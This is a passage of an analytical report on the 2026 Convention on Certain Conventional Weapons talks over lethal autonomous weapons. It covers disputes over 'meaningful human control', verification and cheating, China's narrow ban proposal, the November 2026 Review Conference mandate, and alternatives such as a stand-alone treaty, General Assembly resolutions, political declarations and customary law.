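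Even with such evidence, two problems would remain. If autonomy allowed the army to carry out 300 attacks instead of 100, a 2% error rate would produce six wrongful strikes instead of four. The error rate may also vary widely between places. An overall rate of 2% could consist of 0.5% on open roads and 8% in towns, if a fifth of the attacks took place in towns. IHL requires precautions in each attack, so somebody has to decide whether the weapon is good enough for the street where it would be used. Someone who makes that decision, and keeps the weapon out of the street if it is not good enough, is exercising control.

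The argument from effects therefore defeats a duty to approve every target or to remain able to abort every attack, regardless of the weapon or its location, but not a duty to anticipate and limit each attack's effects, since that duty concerns effects. The 2023 draft articles sponsored by the United States include such a requirement for the development of autonomous weapons, and the US delegation proposed direct or indirect control in the final week of the 2026 talks.

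This makes the American refusal to accept the phrase "human control" in March 2026 seem less significant than it sounded, though the substitute, "good faith human judgement and care", is weaker in one respect. It would protect a commander who honestly misjudged an attack, but it might also protect one who never learned how the weapon worked, unless "care" includes a duty to find out. According to Varella, many delegations considered the substitute insufficient to protect civilians or uphold the law.

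### Vague words, and who interprets them

There is no agreed definition of "meaningful" human control, and the United States argues that no single threshold could suit every weapon. For example, the Lieber Institute notes that a defence against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

However, the Pentagon's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is just as open-ended. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security analysis of Directive 3000.09, cites a 2016 US statement that the government left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level changes with the environment. The US Department of Defense kept the phrase in 2023, and an official called that edition "a clarification, not a major change", according to the department's announcement, carried by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing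 programme.

Commentators disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires. The Lieber Institute takes it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon's functions, and to intervene in and override them when necessary. Just Security holds that control need not be constant, but that those who authorise and operate a weapon must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. A Harpy with no link to its crew would struggle to meet the Lieber Institute's definition but could meet Just Security's.

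The United States therefore has little ground to complain about vagueness in itself. Its better argument is that the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons under the directive, whereas under a treaty, foreign courts, rival governments and campaigners would apply an equally open term to American strikes, often with hindsight and without the facts. An enemy could allege a lack of "meaningful" control after any strike that went wrong. To rebut the charge, the United States might have to publish how the weapon works and what its operators saw.

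IHL has dealt with imprecise terms before. An attacker may not cause "excessive" civilian harm and must take "feasible" precautions, but neither term has a numerical threshold. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, an international tribunal assessed excessive harm by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Under this test, commanders are not judged in hindsight, but they are not excused for ignoring what they could have known.

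Drafters can also define an open term in the treaty. The CCW's amended mines protocol, for example, lists four circumstances for armies to consider when deciding which precautions are "feasible": the effect of the mines on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists, possible protective measures such as fences and warnings, whether alternatives are available, and the military need for the minefield. All six states in the table above are parties to that protocol.

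Armed forces use open standards about AI as well. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and British defence doctrine refers to meaningful human control achieved through context-appropriate human involvement. The United States and Türkiye both belong to NATO. But because these are policies, they show that a military can work with such phrases, not that a government would let a court enforce them.

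The comparison with "excessive" is also limited, because lawyers could draw on long experience of bombardment to give that word a meaning, while experience with autonomous weapons is short and mostly secret. A treaty that only required "meaningful human control" would deserve the objection that it is too vague. If it also specified the information operators need and the limits they must set, it would mostly avoid that objection. However, the United States also objects to fixed thresholds, which include precise limits. If open wording is too vague and precise wording too rigid, drafters are left with something like the mines protocol's method, an open term with a list of circumstances.

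Letting each state interpret its own standard works only if the state is strict with itself. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its guidelines on responsible AI (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The finding shows how hard it is for a large organisation to follow flexible guidance. It does not show that anyone violated the rules on autonomous weapons, which are in a separate directive. The public knows about the finding only because American law gives outside auditors access to the Pentagon.

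### Duties from treaties that a state never joined

Türkiye worries that a new text could indirectly bind it to Additional Protocol I, which it never joined. Under international law, a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. Yet a text on autonomous weapons could repeat the Protocol's duties, such as the weapons review in Article 36, and apply them to all states.

Such a text could have legal consequences even if it were not binding. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated states' consent to certain UN resolutions as evidence of what they believed the law to be. A court might similarly treat the expert group's consensus as evidence that customary law requires weapons reviews.

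Türkiye's delegate addressed this risk on 4 September 2026, in a statement for the record. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements do not change any state's obligations, even where the text uses "must". Türkiye added that it accepted the text as a "technical reference", and that accepting the wording did not mean recognising it as settled customary law. A court would therefore find it difficult to use Türkiye's consent as evidence of custom.

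The United States made a milder version of the point on 3 September, when its delegate noted that the delegations are parties to different treaties and hold different legal views. The revised draft the chair had circulated that morning already made some allowance for these differences.

The worry is plausible, since some treaty supporters do want to remove such distinctions. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch acknowledged that weapons reviews are a legal obligation for "many states", but asked the chair to delete words that set measures such as reviews apart from states' existing legal obligations. It argued that provisions on preventing harm throughout a weapon's life should carry no less weight than the rest of the text, particularly if the text became binding.

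This objection applies to a text that treats the rules of Additional Protocol I as binding on all states. It does not apply to a new CCW protocol that sets out its own duty, because that protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. Drafters could, for example, write out the duty to test a weapon without mentioning Article 36, and add a sentence preserving each state's position on other treaties. Staying outside Additional Protocol I also does not by itself exempt a state from customary rules, which, according to the ICRC's list, include the duties to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks.

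### Speed, jamming and limits set in advance

Military planners value autonomy most when people are too slow or cannot communicate with the weapon. A person who has to approve each interception may let a missile through. A drone that needs a radio signal becomes useless when the enemy jams that signal. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States is concerned that a rigid requirement could keep operators in "constant manual mode" while their enemies face no such restriction.

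Jamming is already a practical concern in the war in Ukraine. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed an autonomous loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. Just Security writes that it can operate without radio control and can reportedly find, select and attack targets on its own. An army whose drones all depend on a live link would be at a disadvantage against an opponent with such weapons.

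But people can impose many limits before a weapon loses its radio link. A munition can store a search area, a time limit and a maximum number of strikes, and jamming does not erase them. The ICRC (2026) recommends restricting targets to military objectives by nature, which does not depend on a radio signal either. Türkiye comes close to accepting this approach in its statement. It interprets the measure on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has already authorised.

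Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, an attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, illustrates how this can work. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their course after losing the signal, pick out targets with onboard cameras and software, and detonate. The operators exercised their judgement before the drones lost the signal, and the targets were in places that civilians had little reason to enter.

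Advance limits have a military disadvantage that their supporters sometimes overlook. A missile launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour may, 15 minutes after it was last seen, be anywhere within 10 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A munition confined to 10 square kilometres would search only 3% of that area. If the sighting is three minutes old, the launcher can have travelled only two kilometres, and the same munition would cover about 80% of the possible area.

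The limit thus hinders the army most when its information is old, which is also when a wide search exposes the most civilians to mistakes. Just Security describes a similar problem with a swarm of drones sent against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is doubtful whether the commander's decision to attack the formation still extends to a search for each tank.

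Speed and jamming are good reasons not to require live approval or a working abort function in every attack, but they do not justify rejecting limits set before launch. An army that also rejects those limits is saying that it wants to hit targets it has lost track of, in places it knows little about. It may have a serious military reason for this, but it is then arguing from military advantage. The existing rule against attacks whose effects nobody can limit is already an obstacle to such attacks.

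### Cheating and verification

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be very hard to verify. The same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack alone, depending on its software and its orders. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Inspecting an Altius would show what it can do, but not how its crew use it.

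If nobody can detect cheating, a state that complies with the duty may lose to one that does not. Breaking Defense (2023) reported, after receiving a statement from the State Department, that American officials feared a treaty would hobble legitimate and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. This concern has since become official doctrine. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

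Recent experience with landmines supports this fear. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. They withdrew openly, and Russia, which never joined, had no treaty promise to break. Still, they had accepted a restriction that their most dangerous neighbour had not, and they gave it up when they thought they might have to fight. All but Finland have also sponsored the American-backed draft articles on autonomous weapons, which create no legal obligations.

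The usual reply to the objection that such a duty would be hard to verify is that nobody verifies compliance with IHL in advance. No inspector checks whether commanders weigh civilian harm before an attack. States accept the rule on proportionality because they train their forces to follow it, fear prosecution and disgrace, and hope for some restraint from the enemy. If difficulty of verification were enough reason to reject a rule, states would have to reject most of the law on attacks.

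This reply is stronger for some duties than for others, because the temptation to cheat depends on how much a state gives up by complying. Testing a munition in snow before using it there costs money, but it also shows the army whether the munition works. An army that sets a search area gives up some targets but wastes fewer munitions on false targets such as tractors. It can reasonably comply with such duties even if it suspects that its enemy does not. But where jamming is common, one side could gain a decisive advantage by ignoring a rule that grounded every drone without a live link, and each side would know that the other was tempted.

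The fear of cheating is also an odd reason to prefer voluntary norms, since a government that would secretly break a treaty could openly ignore a code of conduct. A code appeals to cautious governments mainly because they can abandon it as soon as their enemies do. Treaty drafters could offer some of the same reassurance by making the duty apply only between states that have joined the treaty, a looser version of the condition in the 1907 convention on naval mines.

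Some governments that might complain about verification also resist the openness it would need. In its statement, Türkiye insists that nothing in the elements requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. States have good reason to keep source code secret, since an enemy could use it to deceive the weapon. But secrecy makes it harder for others to assess a state's compliance, and Türkiye's condition would rule out one of the few ways to check what a weapon's software does.

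### China's narrow ban

Unlike the other five states, China has supported a binding ban for years. In 2018 it said it wanted a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It disagrees with the treaty's supporters about which weapons the ban should cover.

A Chinese working paper of 2022 divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable ones have at least five characteristics. They are lethal, operate without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that expand their abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban covers almost nothing that an army would want, and a munition that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful.

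Under China's scheme, acceptable weapons remain under human control at all times, and people can suspend them at any moment. Read literally, this is stricter than anything the United States has offered. A Harpy without a data link is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the scheme. It is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it, but it is not unacceptable because it homes in on radars and does not learn. The scheme therefore does not determine whether a crew may launch it.

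A narrow definition can reduce a duty as effectively as open opposition. *Make It or Break It* (Varella 2025) reports that at the September 2025 session, China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the name of the weapons, arguing that the group's mandate uses it. Japan, South Korea and Ukraine took the same position, so support for the word is not limited to governments that oppose regulation. Norway, Switzerland and many others replied that IHL does not distinguish weapons by their lethality.

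The word "identify" caused a similar dispute. Some delegations took it to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, which autonomous weapons normally do, while others took it to mean creating the profile. The ICRC warned that under the second reading the rules would apply only to weapons that create their own target profiles, which many autonomous weapons cannot do. Varella suspects that some governments use such arguments to prolong the talks. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found in March that international forums still had no agreed definition.

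China accepts that people should control the weapons that remain legal, and even that a treaty could ban some weapons, so its approach does not defeat the case for a duty of human control. But supporters of the duty who count China as an ally may find that they agree with it on a ban whose main effect is to leave existing weapons legal.

### Military interest and the freedom to change course

The governments making these legal arguments are investing heavily in autonomous weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, less than four weeks after the expert group finished, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command to bring together and improve military drone operations. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee that wants human judgment written into American law also urged the Pentagon to "maximize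 uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

Türkiye has a drone industry to protect. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that forces allied with Libya's government had attacked retreating fighters with a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that had no data connection to an operator. Its maker, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously. On 4 September 2026, Türkiye asked the group to record that its report does not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity.

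Defence interests help to explain why some governments still resist a binding duty after drafters have met their objections to the wording. Precise limits would help if vagueness were the decisive concern, as would limits set in advance if it were jamming. These interests do not make a legal argument wrong, because IHL has always been a compromise between military needs and humanity. Russia openly asked the expert group to weigh them.

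The United States shows this most clearly, because it already requires much of what such a duty would contain from its own forces. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". Applied to weapons, this requirement could be stricter than the expert group's elements, which allow people to exercise control indirectly. But the words "as needed" leave the Pentagon room to decide otherwise for a particular weapon.

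A treaty would take away a state's freedom to change the standard alone. Under the same memorandum, the Pentagon must review Directive 3000.09 every year, and the first update was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The president can order such a revision without asking Congress or any other government, and the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A party to the CCW can leave one of its protocols, but the withdrawal takes effect only after a year. If the party is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

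The government also protects this freedom at home. Varella writes that the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's contract terms barring the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's summary of the June memorandum, says that no company or other outsider may disable or modify military AI without prior approval.

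The United States also opposed a binding instrument before the current drafts and the current administration. In 2021, the American official Josh Dorosin told the expert group that the best way forward was a "non-binding code of conduct", as SpaceWar reported. The United States has kept that preference through many changes to the text.

Türkiye distinguished even more plainly between the content of the elements and their legal form. Its delegate called the elements a significant achievement and a solid basis for further work, after the chair had removed or softened most of what Türkiye found difficult. In the same statement, the delegate repeated that the group's work should not lead to a legally binding instrument or serve as the basis for one.

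## Can the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produce a binding rule, and what are the alternatives?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can produce a binding rule on autonomous weapons only if none of its 128 parties objects. In November 2026 its Seventh Review Conference told the expert group to write an instrument by 2028, but did not decide whether it should be binding. States that want a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the CCW and adopt it by majority vote, probably without the United States and Russia.

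### How the convention makes law

To add a protocol to the convention, the parties normally agree on a mandate, negotiate a text and adopt it at a conference. Each government then decides whether to accept the protocol, often after a vote in its parliament. The protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that have.

Article 8 of the convention lets any party propose a new protocol, but the parties can adopt it only in the same way the convention was adopted. States adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote, and the parties have worked by consensus ever since. A single government can therefore block a mandate or the adoption of a text, even if it never intended to join the protocol. Once the parties have adopted a protocol, that government can decline to join but can no longer block it.

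Japan defended this method in a 2024 submission to the United Nations. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the government argued that rules made by agreement are more effective in a severe security environment, and that every state concerned must take part, including those with advanced technology. The drawback is that the states with the most to lose from a rule help decide how strict it can be.

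A CCW protocol also applies less widely than some other treaties. Under Article 7 of the convention, states that have accepted a protocol must follow it when fighting one another, but must follow it against an enemy outside the protocol only if that enemy also accepts and applies it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines forbids its parties to use these mines against anyone. A government that expects to fight an enemy that would not follow the rules therefore gives up less by joining a CCW protocol than by joining a treaty like the mine ban.

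### Precedents from 1995 to 2011

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is treaty supporters' favourite precedent because it banned a weapon that armies had hardly begun to field. Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for the ban for years. The United States had its own laser programmes and dropped its opposition only shortly before the conference opened. It joined the protocol in 2009, later than Russia, China, India and Israel. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026.

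The Convention's procedure can produce a ban in advance when the major powers do not much want the weapon, as it did with blinding lasers. Armies lost little by giving those up, because ordinary weapons already did the same job and the protocol left laser rangefinders and target designators legal. Autonomy is harder to give up because several of the same governments expect to need it against missiles, jamming and swarms of drones.

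In December 2002 the parties to the CCW told their experts to negotiate "an instrument" on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, without specifying that it should be binding. Less than a year later they adopted it as Protocol V, so a mandate that leaves the legal form open can still lead to a binding rule. The precedent is limited, though, because the experts had been instructed to *negotiate* and because a duty to help clear up after a war does not deprive any party of a weapon. The last CCW limit on using particular weapons was the amended mines protocol of May 1996. If one counts only such limits, the Guardian was right to report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

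Other attempts failed, including one at the Third Review Conference in 2006, where some states wanted a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines, mainly those that destroy vehicles. According to the UN summary record, South Korea's delegate said in a closing statement that it was regrettable that the parties were not really willing even to negotiate one.

In 2011, the Convention's Fourth Review Conference failed to adopt a draft protocol on cluster munitions. The draft would have banned those made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that met certain technical conditions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel could have accepted such a protocol. About 50 other states rejected the draft, most of them already parties to the stricter 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans nearly all such weapons. They argued that a weaker treaty would make the weapons acceptable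 again.

Consensus lets both supporters and opponents of a strict rule block a text. In 2011, states that wanted a strict rule on cluster munitions stopped a lenient one that would have covered most of the world's stockpiles. The same could happen with autonomous weapons if the major powers offer a protocol that only restates existing law and states such as Austria decide it would do more harm than good.

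### The experts' instructions since 2014

The parties have slowly widened their experts' mandate. In 2013 they agreed on a mandate only "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised (Digital Watch). In 2021 they asked the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022).

The 2023 mandate, which produced the set of elements, was the group's first to last three years, and the group needed nearly all of that time. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the parties wanted the work finished before the end of 2025 if possible, but gave the group until the Review Conference at the end of 2026.

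None of these mandates authorised negotiations on a treaty. The campaign group Article 36 nevertheless saw the drafting as a chance to bring policies closer together and prepare a treaty with broad membership (*CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, 2025). It was partly right, since the Group of Governmental Experts had a common text by September 2026, though states gave up several safeguards to get it.

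### Five days in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The ICRC and campaign groups attend CCW meetings as observers, so the dispute affected some of the organisations that had pressed hardest for a treaty.

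The parties had already shortened their annual meeting a year earlier, to 31 minutes according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. The president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be shortened.

In 2026 the parties did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference. 日本時事新聞, citing the final document, reports that they also failed to agree on the introductory part of a final declaration and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols work. The conference is held every five years to conduct that review. The final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

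The parties still managed to reach a decision on autonomous weapons. They had several proposals for a new mandate before them. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States asked for a non-binding instrument that states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November with a plan to negotiate a protocol within a year. They wanted states to settle the remaining points during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also submitted a paper calling for a binding instrument.

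| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days | Total by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year | 30 |
| Seven states led by Austria and others | Protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 | 25 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | Protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year | 30 |
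| Decision of the conference | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year | 20 |

The decision combines the 2028 deadline of the third proposal with the ten days a year that the United States wanted. As a result, the expert group has fewer days than under any of the rival plans. It had 30 days over three years to agree on the elements, and now has 20 days to turn them into a complete instrument and recommend its legal form. Informal consultations between sessions can make up for part of the shortfall, as they did in 2026.

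The talks ran through the night and ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Reports differ over who prevented a stronger result. The Guardian's account, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, stresses Russian objections. Jurist names the United States and Russia, and RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Genève* (2026) adds Israel. These accounts can all be true, because several states can oppose a mandate while only one makes the final objection. They also suggest that winning over Russia alone would not have been enough.

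Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count midway through the week. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A state open to negotiations may still want a weak treaty or refuse to join. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reported that 66 CCW parties, just over half, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. The higher number in November probably reflects both growing support and a broader criterion for counting states.

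Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. Campaign groups thought it disappointing and the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a press report reposted by Ziegler (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both the praise and the criticism are reasonable. The parties moved from the elements of an instrument to the instrument itself, which opponents of a treaty could have refused, but they accepted no obligation to make it law.

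### What the mandate permits

The conference endorsed the elements of September 2026 and instructed the group to write an instrument based on them. The instrument should set out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states can implement them. The group must also consider whether states need to codify and develop the law. This leaves room for the two bans the ICRC still wants, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those with unpredictable effects.

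In its report, the group will recommend what legal nature and form the instrument should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair reports on progress when the parties meet from 10 to 12 November. The full report is due at the parties' meeting in 2028.

The mandate uses the verb "elaborate", not "negotiate". Delegates do much the same work under either verb, proposing wording, objecting to it and looking for compromises. But a government that agrees to negotiate accepts at least that an agreement is the aim, while one that agrees to elaborate a text can insist throughout that it has promised nothing. The advance over the 2021 mandate, which also used "elaborate", is that the group is now to elaborate an instrument rather than "possible measures".

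Drafting is harder while the text's legal force is undecided. A government may accept strict wording in a voluntary text but refuse it in a treaty, so it may not commit to any wording until it knows which it is negotiating. In September 2026 the chair deleted a paragraph partly because its "shall" sounded like treaty language. Delegates will face this problem in almost every paragraph of a complete instrument. One solution is to write the text as a draft protocol and let the parties decide at the end whether to adopt it as one, but opponents of a treaty have good reason to resist that.

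One state can still stop a protocol at several points, even if the other 127 parties want one in August 2028. It can refuse to accept a paragraph, which prevents the group from sending an agreed text. Because the group adopts its report by consensus, the state can also accept the text but block a recommendation to make it binding. If it lets the recommendation pass, it can object when the parties meet to act on it. It can also delay any of these meetings by refusing to adopt the agenda, although the Review Conference showed that the parties can take a decision without an agenda if nobody objects to the decision itself.

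The 127 would then have to accept a voluntary instrument, extend the talks or take the text to another forum. An objector loses little from deadlock because existing law continues to apply. Russia and the United States both say existing law is sufficient. An objector has more reason to compromise if it believes the others would otherwise write a stricter treaty without it. The alternatives therefore matter even to governments that would prefer to stay within the CCW.

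### Routes outside the convention

| Route | Likely participation | Legal force | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | All 128 parties may take part in the drafting; each decides whether to join | Binds states that join | Report due in 2028; no deadline for a protocol |
| General Assembly resolution | All UN members | A recommendation | Possible every year |
| Stand-alone treaty | Mainly states that already want one | Binds states that join | 11 to 15 months of talks for landmines and cluster munitions |
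| Political declaration | Any government that endorses it | None | Months |
| Customary law | All states except persistent objectors | Binding | Usually many years |

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block it. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The full Assembly then votes on the resolution, usually with a similar result.

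| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The vote totals have hardly changed in four years, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. The resolution that the committee approved on 29 October 2026 calls on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiate an instrument. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two, while India opposed only the first. China abstained in 2026.

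A government gives up very little by voting for such a resolution. The 163 states that did so did not commit themselves to a treaty, and some may have hoped for a voluntary instrument. The vote is good evidence that most governments want the talks to advance, but weaker evidence of how many would sign a ban.

The Assembly can also turn a blocked text into a treaty. At a UN conference in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in 2014. If one or two states blocked an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2028, the others could take it to the Assembly in the same way.

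Supporters would then have a treaty they had softened to accommodate governments that refused to join. The negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty accepted the same drawback because the alternative was to reopen compromises that had taken years to reach. On autonomous weapons, many supporters would want to restore the deleted provisions first, and each restored provision might drive away a few of the more hesitant states.

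### A stand-alone treaty

Supporters of a binding rule could avoid the CCW's consensus rule from the start by negotiating among themselves outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. In October 1996 Canada invited governments disappointed by that year's CCW mines protocol to conclude a complete ban on landmines, and they adopted one 11 months later. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, shortly after the CCW's parties had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban.

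The *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, traces the conferences that followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. At Wellington, governments welcomed Ireland's invitation to negotiate a binding instrument in Dublin prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, 15 months after the process began. Governments had to endorse the aim before joining, so opponents had no reason to attend and could not block the treaty.

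The participants had also promised to keep working on the problem "in all relevant fora". A separate treaty process therefore need not end the CCW's work. But the 2011 failure shows that a separate treaty can later obstruct agreement in the CCW. Once many states had a strict ban, they had little reason to accept a lenient protocol, even though it would have bound countries that the ban did not.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have fewer natural leaders than those two. Canada, which led on landmines, has sponsored the non-binding draft articles backed by the United States. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the other sponsors of the one-year plan could lead instead, starting from the group that already supports a CCW protocol. The ban would also be harder to define than the one on landmines, which everyone could identify, because states still disagree over which uses of which systems count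 as autonomous.

The two-year mandate may also delay such a process. A government unsure about leaving the CCW can now say it wants to see the 2028 report first, which is sensible because the report may settle much of the wording. Waiting also helps opponents of a treaty, because armies will have bought and deployed more autonomous weapons by then and will find it harder to give them up.

### Political declarations

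Governments can endorse a political declaration within months, without parliamentary approval and without exposing themselves to legal claims. In February 2023 the United States published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Endorsing states commit to testing military AI, training its users and building in safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments overlap considerably with the expert group's measures for human control.

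The other main series of declarations comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. At the first summit, in The Hague, the United States and China supported a call to action. About 60 states endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the resulting declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

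The United States argues for non-binding instruments on the grounds that they can adapt quickly, but REAIM shows that they can lose support just as quickly. A new administration can stop endorsing such texts without giving notice or reasons, whereas a party to a CCW protocol must wait a year to leave.

Declarations are still useful for matters that a treaty would handle badly, such as sharing test methods. They can also help a later treaty by getting armies used to its requirements. For example, a ministry that has already bought munitions with a deactivation function has less reason to oppose a treaty requiring one. But a declaration cannot give a victim, a court or another government the right to insist that anyone use that function.

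### Customary law

States could also become bound through customary law, without signing a treaty. In its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule can form even in a short period, but only if state practice, including that of states whose interests are specially affected, is extensive and virtually uniform. For autonomous weapons, the specially affected states would presumably include the main producers and users.

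State practice is difficult to observe, because footage of a strike rarely shows who selected the target and armies keep their rules of engagement secret. Published policies such as the Pentagon's directive are easier to find, but a government may require human judgement as a matter of policy while denying that the law obliges it to. The practice would then do little to establish a customary rule, because states must also believe that the law requires it.

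The General Assembly's votes could be some evidence of such a belief. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, however, the Court found that resolutions against using those weapons did not establish one, because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. Only five states opposed the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons, but they include some of the most important users. The resolution also calls for negotiations, which implies that its supporters think the law still needs additions.

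The elements have broader support, because no party blocked them. They are better evidence for existing duties, such as distinguishing military from civilian targets, than for a new duty of human control. Türkiye put on record that its consent did not mean it recognised the text as customary law. A state that consistently objects while a rule is forming can stay exempt from it, so even if a customary rule formed, it might not bind the governments that resist a treaty.

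Custom may contribute more by extending treaty rules to states that have not joined the treaty. The ICRC listed the ban on blinding lasers as customary law ten years after the protocol containing it was adopted. The rules in a protocol on autonomous weapons could also become customary law if states outside it followed them and stopped objecting to them.

### A treaty without the main military powers

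The usual objection to a stand-alone treaty is that it would restrain only the states that cause the least concern. 日本時事新聞 applies this objection to Japan. Russia, North Korea and the United States opposed the October resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them would bind Japan while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. The objection is strongest for a country beside a well-armed rival and has little force for New Zealand or Panama, which would give up almost nothing.

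Supporters answer that the landmine and cluster munitions treaties influenced governments that never joined. More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but for many years it hardly used such mines. In July 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the US defence secretary ordered American forces to use, from the end of 2018, only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, after orders dried up and the weapons became unpopular with investors.

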